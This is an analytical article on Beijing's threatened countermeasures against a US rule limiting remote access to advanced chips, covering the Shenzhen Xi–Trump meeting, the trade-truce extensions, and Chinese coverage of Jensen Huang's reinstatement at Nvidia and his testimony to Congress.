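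Neither that announcement nor Moolenaar's statement mentions Jensen Huang. Both justify the rule as a way to stop China getting around existing controls, as Lawler had argued the year before. Megaspeed ties the rule to the scandal more closely than Huang does, because it rented chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. The smuggling it is suspected of was already illegal, so the new limit on remote access matters for the part of its business that had been lawful.

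## Beijing's threat of countermeasures and what followed

On 17 November, the day after the US Commerce Department released the remote access rule, China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen two days later without announcing any agreement on chips. On 24 November China's commerce ministry postponed a ban on selling gallium and other chipmaking materials to the United States. By 6 December there was no public record of any Chinese countermeasure against the rule.

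### Two statements on one day

Guo Jiakun spoke first, at the foreign ministry's afternoon briefing. He accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries, and called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's term for US law applied to companies and dealings outside the United States. The rule does apply abroad, since a Malaysian operator may need an American licence to rent out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary.

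The commerce ministry's statement followed that evening. National Business Daily posted the Chinese text at 20:30, and Global Times published an English version an hour later, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

| | Foreign ministry | Commerce ministry |
|---|---|---|
| What the US departed from | "common understandings between the two countries" | "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" |
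| Request to the US | None | Return to "consultation and cooperation" |
| What China will do | "what is necessary" | "take countermeasures" |
| Condition | None | If the US should "insist on going its own way" |

Guo's warning was unconditional, but it did not specify what China would do. He had used much the same phrase on 30 October about American plans for Chinese telecoms companies. His ministry can bar organisations in China from dealing with named American companies, as it has done with defence firms, but the commerce ministry runs export controls. "Countermeasures" (反制措施) is also a term in China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which the commerce ministry had cited a week earlier, among other laws, as a basis for blacklisting American companies. Exporters in either country would therefore have had more reason to worry about the evening statement than about the afternoon one.

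The commerce ministry's threat in November went beyond its standard reply to a new chip restriction. On 4 June its spokesperson He Yongqian answered a question about an earlier American move to close "loopholes" in chip controls, apparently the May guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. She made similar complaints about supply chains and urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", but made no threat, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

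The threat was flexible because it applied only if the US "persisted". The Chinese text uses 一意孤行, which means stubbornly following one's own course against advice. The Commerce Department had already issued the rule, although some foreign coverage treated it as a proposal that Washington might still drop. Stanciuc, for instance, wrote that China would hit back if the US "goes ahead". With the rule already issued, "persisting" could have meant letting it take effect on 19 November, keeping it after the public comment period ends in January, or refusing licences to data centres with Chinese customers. The ministry did not say which, so Beijing could decide for itself when the US had met the condition. American officials could also ease the dispute without withdrawing the rule, because they will decide licences for rented computing power case by case.

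The foreign ministry's transcript gives the wrong date for the rule. Phoenix TV's question dates it to 16 October, almost two weeks before the first newspaper report about Alice Huang, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the rule came out before the scandal. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) has the correct date, Monday 16 November.

Phoenix TV also described only half of the rule. Its reporter gave the title, which includes the words "remote access", but asked about the licences for shipping chips to Singapore and four other countries. Guo's answer fits the licensing part best. Nobody asked him about the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which was the subject of the question to the commerce ministry.

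Later in the briefing, AFP asked whether Guo knew of any firms in China that had obtained Nvidia technology from Megaspeed, Alice Huang's former company. Guo said he had just answered a related question and that China's position on American chip exports was "consistent", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. He had given the same answer on 9 and 11 November. Although he criticised the American rule, he did not deny that Chinese companies had received the chips it was meant to stop.

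Neither ministry mentioned Jensen Huang or the spy allegation, although Mao Ning had warned on 12 November against using the allegation as a pretext for restricting technology, and a restriction followed four days later. The ministries may have avoided the subject because Trump was about to arrive, and an argument about spying would have kept the scandal in the news during his visit.

### What had the presidents agreed?

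The commerce ministry said that Washington had departed from a consensus between Xi and Trump. Guo made a similar charge but, in the foreign ministry's English version of his remarks, referred to understandings between the two countries. Neither ministry said which understanding it meant. The public ones come from the trade truce and the presidents' meetings in 2026.

The truce dates from October 2025, when negotiators in Kuala Lumpur agreed to halt a year of escalating tariffs and export controls. Xi and Trump met in Busan, South Korea, a few days later. The US agreed to keep an additional 24% tariff on Chinese goods suspended for a year, and China adjusted its own measures in return. In September 2026 the two sides extended the arrangement by only two months, to 10 January 2027. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that both governments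 had complaints by then. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was buying the promised 25 million tons of soybeans but lagging on $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials said rare earth deliveries were also falling short.

When the presidents met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, they had also set up a Board of Trade, agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and promised to communicate better about the risks of AI (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They had also adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which Mao used on 12 November.

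None of these reported commitments stops Washington from tightening its controls on advanced chips. The account of the September summit lists technology restrictions among the questions left for later talks. Neither ministry reported any private promise about chips between the presidents.

The truce does cover one American export control. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses those companies owned, then suspended this "affiliates rule" as part of the truce. Ma Tong (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that BIS had prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, with effect from 9 November. A week later BIS issued the remote access rule, which applies to companies based on where their parent is headquartered. Beijing could reasonably complain that Washington had suspended one rule reaching Chinese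 subsidiaries and then written another. That complaint would be about the spirit of the truce, because the US had kept the affiliates rule suspended, as promised.

### The extensions of 9 November

China had carried out its side of the September agreement a week before the rule. Reports on 9 November that it had extended the suspension of measures against listed American companies were correct, but they concerned two separate lists. China had imposed the measures for both lists in April 2025.

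The commerce ministry extended its suspension of measures against 16 American entities on its export control list for two months from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The measures would otherwise bar Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. China also extended its suspension of measures against another 11 on the unreliable entity list for the same period, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Those measures would otherwise forbid the entities to trade with China or make new investments there.

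Calling this a "suspension" slightly overstates the change. Exporters selling dual-use items to the 16 entities still had to apply for a licence, and Chinese companies needed approval to deal with the other 11. The ministry said it would approve applications that met the requirements. The entities remained on the lists, and officials could make trade with them harder by rejecting applications.

The same day, China also extended its suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods and its waiver of special port fees for ships with American links. It kept charging a separate 10% tariff. Washington had announced its own extensions three days earlier, when Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, held a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The 9 November decisions were part of this exchange and came before both Huang's resignation and the rule, so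 they were not a reaction to either.

### What China could do to the United States

Beijing had several ways to carry out the commerce ministry's threat, and the most powerful involved minerals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. Since April 2025 exporters have needed licences for seven of these metals, and the commerce ministry can put pressure on foreign buyers by approving applications slowly.

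China went much further on 9 October 2025, ten days after the US issued the affiliates rule. Its new controls would have required foreign manufacturers to get Chinese permission to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The controls met Beijing's own definition of long-arm jurisdiction. China suspended them the following month under the truce, but by then American manufacturers had seen what restrictions it was prepared to impose.

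The ministry could also end the suspensions on its company lists or add new names to them. Listing a small drone maker with few sales in China is mostly symbolic, but listing a large chip company would hurt the company and its Chinese customers.

Beijing could also investigate American companies. China's competition regulator opened cases against Google in February 2025 and the chip designer Qualcomm that October, in addition to its case against Nvidia. In November 2025 the White House said that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, so Americans would easily recognise a new one as retaliation.

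Nvidia itself was an awkward target for countermeasures. Beijing was already holding back most H200s, and the company had stopped shipping them to China. Officials could have blocked the weaker graphics cards that China's big internet companies had ordered, but those companies were short of computing power, and the American rule was about to make it harder to rent abroad as well.

China had used several of these tools during the truce. On 5 August 2026 it responded to restrictions that the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, had placed on Chinese telecoms companies, testing laboratories, drones and other products. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) listed tighter controls on drone exports to the US, a ban on dealings with six American entities, and a national security review of imported printers and copiers. Another Chinese agency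 suspended follow-up factory inspections by American certification bodies.

Some of these measures copied Washington's actions against Chinese drones and testing laboratories by targeting American drone buyers and certification bodies. Beijing has no obvious equivalent to the remote access rule, because American AI companies do not depend on renting Chinese chips. A proportionate response would probably have had to involve minerals, at greater risk to the truce.

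The commerce ministry called the August package "overall restrained" and warned of further countermeasures if the US insisted on new restrictions aimed at Chinese entities. The November rule is such a restriction. Beijing had now warned twice, and it had already retaliated in August despite the truce.

### One warning carried out, one not

The closest precedent is from December 2024. On 2 December the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China and blacklisted 140 companies, most of them Chinese. China's commerce ministry said it would take "necessary measures", and the next day it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in specialised semiconductors, and China produces almost all of the world's gallium.

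The threat of 12 October 2025 ended differently. Trump had responded to China's new rare earth controls by announcing an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November. The commerce ministry said that if the US persisted (again 一意孤行), China would take corresponding measures. Negotiators then reached the Kuala Lumpur agreement, Trump dropped the tariff and China did not retaliate. The threat was hardly a bluff, because the US did not impose the tariff the ministry had warned against.

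The wording of these threats is a poor guide to what follows. The vaguer phrase, "necessary measures", came a day before a damaging export ban, while the conditional threat sounded more specific and was followed by a deal. Beijing's chances of gaining something by negotiating probably mattered more. In December 2024 Joe Biden had seven weeks left in office and little to offer, whereas Xi was about to meet Trump in both October 2025 and November 2026.

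### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November, and Xi met him at the airport. Ng reported that Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. They held talks the next afternoon, with Bessent sitting beside Trump. The remote access rule, which Bessent's department had helped write, took effect the same day.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account in English, does not mention chips, export controls or countermeasures. According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive" relationship, and Xi asked for more communication on trade so that they could "address each other's concerns". He also called for cooperation on the safety risks of AI and said people must keep AI under control.

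Xinhua's longer Chinese version comes a little closer to the dispute, reporting that Xi said the countries should manage differences they could not resolve at once and keep them from escalating. According to the same version, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (AI), and said that each side's concerns should get fair treatment. The English version leaves out those remarks. Xi may have had the chip rule in mind, but his words would also apply to tariffs or soybeans.

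American accounts report no agreement on chips. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about farm purchases, Iran and the Board of Trade. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported only Xi's broader point about human control and did not mention the armed forces.

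China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that Trump appeared to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which the US would limit China's access to, and less advanced American products, which it would keep selling. This indicated US policy but did not commit him to anything. The first accounts of the meeting gave no start date for the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, although Trump and Xi also met Russia's Vladimir Putin that day and issued a declaration on global security.

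Readouts are selective, so Xi may have raised the rule in private. If he did, Beijing chose not to tell the public, even though its commerce ministry had threatened retaliation two days earlier. Guo took no questions about chips at the foreign ministry's briefings on 19 or 20 November.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said in the China Money Network article that officials in Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions inside the Trump administration, which gave them a reason to protect their relationship with the president. Trump had given them some encouragement by playing down the spy allegation, saying American officials considered "any pretty woman that comes from China" to be a spy. Xi was due to see him again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and retaliating in November would have put that meeting at risk.

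Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, was less hopeful about what friendship with Trump could achieve. He called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change the American decision to compete with China, and that the aftermath of Huang's resignation could worsen the technology dispute.

### An extension instead of a ban

The best test of the threat came a week after the commerce ministry made it. Under the truce, China had suspended its December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for a year, and the suspension was due to expire on 27 November. Beijing could have restored the ban by letting the suspension expire, without designing a new countermeasure.

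On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that the decision also keeps stricter checks on graphite exports suspended. A separate ban on selling dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes remains in force, as it did throughout the truce. Zhou Mi, of the commerce ministry's think tank, said the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

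The extension may have been less generous than that. The governments had agreed in September to extend the truce by two months, and China was probably expected to extend this suspension for the same period. The mineral ban would have come up for renewal later than the other measures only because its suspension had a different end date. Still, the ministry could have withheld the extension in response to the rule, and it went ahead. Whatever its motives, Beijing did not consider the rule's taking effect reason enough to bring back the ban.

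Neither ministry is known to have announced a new export control, company listing or investigation in response to the rule by 6 December, nineteen days after the threat. China's response took one day in December 2024, and the rare earth controls of October 2025 came ten days after the affiliates rule. The August 2026 package, however, came after repeated American restrictions, so a slow response would not be unusual.

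Unannounced retaliation is harder to rule out. Officials can delay rare earth licences or privately advise companies against American products, as they did with Nvidia's H20 in 2025. But US officials were already complaining about rare earth deliveries in September, so a shortage in late November would not by itself show that Beijing was retaliating for the rule. A sudden fall in approvals after 17 November, or a written instruction to Chinese buyers, would be stronger evidence.

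Several deadlines in early 2027 give Beijing further chances to act:

| Date | What happens unless governments change it |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The trade truce ends, along with China's suspension of measures against the 16 and 11 American entities |
| 19 January | Public comment on the remote access rule closes |
| 27 January | China's suspension of the mineral ban ends |
| 17 February | Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit need a US licence to continue |

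The rule will start to affect many existing Chinese customers only on the last of these dates. Until then Beijing can wait to see how many licences the US grants, and use the January deadlines to bargain. But waiting is also risky. William Yang, of the International Crisis Group, told China Money Network that Democrats would press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress met in January, and that Beijing sensed "there might be a storm coming". By then American officials will also have seen whether Beijing acted on its first conditional threat over the rule.

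## State media and officials after Huang's reinstatement

After Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, Chinese state media could no longer present him as someone brought down by American politics. Global Times treated his return as proof that the "Chinese spy" allegation was false, and warned that Washington would soon accuse someone else. The foreign ministry refused to comment. When Huang testified to Congress in December, Global Times ridiculed the senators who questioned him, but by then it was also criticising his views on China.

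### How Huang got his job back

On 17 November Huang said he was willing to return, but that same day Nvidia's board initially ruled it out and began searching for a successor, according to 快科技's *黄仁勋 离开英伟达的11天* (2026). In the seven trading days after he left, the company's shares fell by about 28%, and a petition for his return gathered more than 200,000 signatures.

Mathis (2026) attributed Huang's return partly to President Trump's direct intervention and partly to vocal support from technology executives in *How did Jensen Huang return to Nvidia so quickly?* Parekh (2026), relying on a report by The Information, wrote in *AI* that the board acted after Trump "dialed in". Cole reported that Trump confirmed to CNBC that he had assured the directors that Huang's return posed no risk to national security.

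The board gave much the same reason. It announced that, based on input from senior levels of the US government, it had determined that reinstating Huang "poses no national security risk". The company's shares rose 31.5% that day, to about 5% below their level before he resigned.

The board's chair had told staff that the board accepted Huang's resignation because of his conduct and lack of candour. The government's assurance addressed neither. The falling share price and White House pressure probably did more to change the directors' minds.

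On the day of the reinstatement, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Alice Huang's former company, on a trade blacklist that bars it from buying advanced chips. AFP asked Guo Jiakun about this at the foreign ministry's briefing on 24 November. Guo said China had made its position clear more than once and he had nothing to add, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. He had just told Bloomberg that the ministry had no comment on Jensen Huang's return. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that answer in a two-sentence news item.

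### Did the board's finding settle the spy allegation?

Global Times published its first commentary, *Jensen Huang's dramatic reinstatement* (2026), at 00:33 Beijing time on 24 November, less than three hours after the board's announcement. The unsigned piece called the finding of no risk "clearly a conclusion" about the allegation that Chinese spies had infiltrated Huang. In another article quoted by Cole, the paper described the spy allegations as "entirely fabricated out of thin air".

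The board's finding cannot support this. The directors were deciding whether to employ Jensen Huang, relied on what the administration told them, and had not finished their own investigation into the reported intelligence effort. Trump had been defending Huang in public for two weeks and owned Nvidia shares, so he was not neutral.

The finding could also be correct even if Alice Huang had worked for Chinese intelligence. A suspected agent who has been named in newspapers around the world can hardly approach the same target again, so an executive who was at risk in 2025 may be at little risk afterwards. Investigators had not determined whether Alice Huang reported to the Ministry of State Security. On 4 December, Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) repeated the US attorney general's statements that the Justice Department had reached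 no conclusion about her and that the FBI was investigating her alleged links to the Chinese government.

The rest of the midnight commentary predicted a "Jensen Li" or "Jensen Zhang" incident, using two common Chinese surnames to suggest that ancestry would again be enough to attract suspicion. It said the next "witch hunts" might take the form of investigation letters, delayed export licences, congressional hearings or press exposés. Nobody would need to prove the accusations, it argued, because uncertainty alone makes companies censor themselves.

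This argument is stronger than the claim about the board. Companies do give up lawful business when they cannot tell what a government will tolerate. Nvidia may have done so when it said it would stop shipping the H200 to China, a step the new American rule did not require. Chinese regulators had put Nvidia under similar pressure over the H20 in 2025.

A second article, Chu Daye's *US politicians push stricter chip curbs on China amid Jensen Huang's return* (2026), came out in Global Times that evening. It reported that many lawmakers had seized on the reinstatement to advance "anti-China agendas". Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had called on Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop buyers from diverting legally exported chips to China. Chuck Schumer had promised to investigate any wrongdoing by the Trump administration, Huang and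 other Nvidia executives.

Cotton was plainly taking advantage of the scandal, but he had introduced the bill in May 2025, well before it broke. Schumer's threat was aimed at least as much at Trump as at China. Chu also counted the blacklisting of Megaspeed as part of the "political storm", although US agents had been examining the company since at least June 2025.

### Politics blamed for the exit and the return

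After the resignation, Global Times writers and analysts had argued that political pressure was overriding a company's decisions. Huang's return was a clearer example. The directors had publicly ruled him out, but after the president pressed for him, they took him back and cited the government's advice. Yet Global Times was visibly pleased. Its midnight commentary said The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times "must be displeased with how things turned out".

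The best defence of Global Times is that it criticised political interference both when Huang resigned and when he returned. In Chu's article, Shen Yi of Fudan University wondered whether Nvidia's governance was now decided "not inside its boardroom but in the White House". Zhou Mi, of the commerce ministry's think tank, said Washington had invoked national security to suppress a company and then changed its position because of the stock market. "What can be granted today can just as easily be taken away tomorrow," he warned. A third article, headlined "What is China's takeaway from Jensen Huang's saga?", made the same case about American business as a whole. Welcoming Huang's return is consistent with objecting to how it happened. His return also supports these writers' argument better than his resignation did, because the board openly said it had relied on the government.

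This defence does not cover the spy allegation. Analysts in Chu's article described national security concerns as "political chips" that American politicians play or discard as needed. If that is right, Trump's assurance about Huang may have been one of those chips, particularly as he gave it while Nvidia's shares were collapsing. The midnight commentary nevertheless treated the assurance as settling the matter. It also mocked The New York Times for attributing the comeback to Trump's backing, though 18 hours later the paper that published the commentary quoted Shen saying much the same.

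Ordinary readers were less interested in the politics. Three of the ten most popular topics on Weibo on the morning of 24 November concerned Huang, and some videos of employees cheering him had more than 8.3 million views, according to Global Times' *‘Even a short drama wouldn’t dare to script it’* (2026). Chu also found people complaining that the reversal amounted to share-price manipulation at the expense of investors who had sold. Chen Du, a Chinese technology journalist who used to report from Silicon Valley, said that Huang operates like a "Chinese Uncle" and that the spying claims fall flat with Chinese audiences (Wang, *A Chinese Tech Reporter’s Shrug Over the Jensen Huang Saga*, 2026).

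### Was Beijing pleased?

Steve Tsang, director of the China Institute at SOAS University of London, told Cole that "Beijing could not have been happier with Huang's reinstatement." If the reports about Alice Huang were broadly correct, he said, Jensen Huang's removal had been "arguably an own goal" for China, because an operation meant to exploit his position would have helped remove him from it. Tsang thought the affair had also exposed weak corporate governance in America and an economy that looked dependent on one man. He called the outcome "another windfall gift from Trump" rather than a Chinese win.

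Others had expected Beijing to welcome the resignation. Stuttaford (2026) wrote in *China Wins Twice?* on 12 November that it would, and that China could have gained once from whatever the relationship had given it and again from the political fallout. The two views are partly compatible, since a Chinese official might enjoy Nvidia's troubles and still miss its chief executive. But the company's share price recovered most of its fall when he returned.

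Analysts quoted by Bloomberg expected Huang's return to make little practical difference. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said it might affect the timing and tone of Beijing's response to the chip rules, but that what mattered to Beijing was whether Washington changed the rules. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought the controversy could lead to closer scrutiny of Nvidia and its ties to the administration. George Chen of the consulting firm The Asia Group called Trump the most influential political figure in America. Trump's success in restoring Huang gave Beijing some reason to think it had been right to court him.

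The Straits Times ran the Bloomberg report under the headline *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026). The warning came from the midnight commentary in Global Times. The Chinese government itself said that day that it had no comment on Huang's return.

Beijing's interest in Huang is easy to understand. Catherine Thorbecke wrote on 10 November in The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) that no American had argued harder for selling AI chips to China. She added that people used to explain his lobbying by the billions Nvidia stood to earn, but that this explanation had suddenly become more complicated. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, raised the same suspicion at the December hearing. After Huang testified that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information, Gallego pointed out that spies also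 influence their targets (Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing*). Nvidia's profits are still enough to explain why its chief executive wanted to sell chips, so his lobbying is poor evidence that anyone had influenced him.

Tsang was probably right that Beijing preferred to have Huang back, but he overstated how much Beijing gained from his return. Huang had less influence in Congress than before, the remote access rule was in force, and China was still rationing the chips he wanted to sell. China's decision the next day to keep its mineral ban suspended probably had more to do with the trade truce than with relief about Huang.

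### Global Times turns on Huang's own argument

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors on 1 December. The next day, Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026) accused the lawmakers of "McCarthy-style hysteria" but also criticised Huang. He wanted American customers to receive the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, and American technology to set global standards. The editorial called this a "zero-sum mindset" and judged his aims "broadly consistent" with those of the politicians who wanted to punish him.

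Huang argues for selling to China largely because sales keep the world building on American technology. Beijing has been trying to reduce its dependence on that technology, so Chinese officials could value him as an opponent of US controls and still tell companies to buy from Huawei.

The editorial was less convincing when it offered Huawei's success in 5G as "clear evidence" that American restrictions speed up Chinese technology. Huawei was already one of the world's leading makers of 5G equipment when Washington blacklisted it in 2019. China's AI chipmakers started far behind Nvidia and still depend on advanced manufacturing that American controls make harder to obtain.

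### The smuggling testimony

On 3 December, before the Senate hearing began in Washington, AFP asked Mao Ning about a US lawmaker's account of the closed session, in which Huang had reportedly acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. She replied, "I'm not familiar with the specifics," and called China's position on American chip controls "consistent", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2026* (2026). She did not deny the diversion or say whether China would look into it.

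Later that day Huang told the senators in public that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Liu (2026), in the Global Times article *Absurd questions, political witch hunt*, reported almost the reverse, writing that Huang had again stressed he did not believe "Nvidia chips were diverted to China". The testimony quoted in the article is much narrower. Huang believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so. He could hold both beliefs and still know that smugglers were getting chips into China.

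Xinhua's report was more careful. It quoted Huang as saying of Megaspeed, "I want to get to the bottom of this," and described new Nvidia technology for detecting smuggling. But it too left out his acknowledgement that smuggling was taking place.

Shen Yi told Liu that the affair was a private matter which Nvidia's board had "already investigated and resolved", and that it became a spy case because the woman was of Chinese descent. Shen had the order of events wrong, since The New York Times reported intelligence officials' suspicions on 29 October, ten days before Huang admitted an affair. The board's inquiry into the reported intelligence effort was also unfinished. Shen's claim that nobody had produced evidence of Huang breaking the law on national security was better supported.

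Much of the other Chinese commentary was about the senators. Elizabeth Warren mispronounced "Alibaba" three times, and Global Times' *US lawmakers making fools of themselves is not just a laughing matter* (2026) used this and other slips to portray Congress as too ignorant to legislate on China. The editorial also listed Senator John Kennedy's question about whether Elvis was still alive among the "bizarre inquiries". According to Liu's article, Kennedy had just asked whether Huang expected senators to believe he was "this naive", so the question was sarcastic. The editorial never mentioned smuggling, but it did make one practical argument, that every ban forces engineers to check their equipment and companies to renegotiate contracts, with Americans paying first.

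Some commentators outside Global Times focused on Huang's ethnicity. The blogger Ren Yi, who writes as Chairman Rabbit, called the hearing "Washington putting a Chinese person on trial", according to *China reacts to Jensen Huang’s congressional grilling* (2026), a New York Times report. Huang is an American citizen born in Taiwan. Others online suggested he come work for Huawei.

### Officials on the hearing and the bills in Congress

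Huang had also told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party was a threat to American national security. Reuters asked Guo on 4 December how the government viewed this and whether it would affect Nvidia's business in China. Guo said China had repeatedly made its position clear. He said "We oppose drawing lines along ideological differences" and objected to turning trade and technology into political and security issues (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 4, 2026* (2026)). He did not criticise Huang by name or threaten Nvidia. The New York Times wrote that Chinese officials "took issue with some of Huang's testimony", which makes Guo's stock answer sound more critical than it was.

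The Chinese text is slightly stronger than the English. Guo used 泛安全化, which means stretching the idea of security to cover too much, and the English version doesn't convey that sense of excess. Chinese readers could also see what he was responding to this time, because the armed forces' news site published the question in full, including Huang's remark about the party (中国军网's *2026年12月4日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026)). In November, several state outlets had removed most of the detail from questions about Nvidia.

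Guo answered the next question much more fully, when CCTV asked about a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology that the UN General Assembly had just adopted. He said abusing export controls and drawing an "iron curtain" of technology "win no support". The resolution let him attack American policy without discussing Huang or smuggled chips.

Nobody at the briefings on 3 and 4 December asked about the Chip Security Act or any other chip bill. On 3 December Reuters asked Mao about a permanent ban on Chinese vehicles that the House planned to vote on the following week. She said protectionism would hurt American companies and consumers and disrupt global supply chains. She urged Washington to "stop politicizing trade issues" but did not threaten retaliation.

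Chinese analysts expected Congress to tighten chip restrictions further. Lihui Tian, a finance professor at Nankai University, told the state-run China National Radio that limiting China's access to high-end computing power had become "an institutional consensus in Washington". Reuters reported on 2 December, in an article that Liu cited, that the Chinese internet companies Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and overseas computing to domestic suppliers. Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia-related spending.
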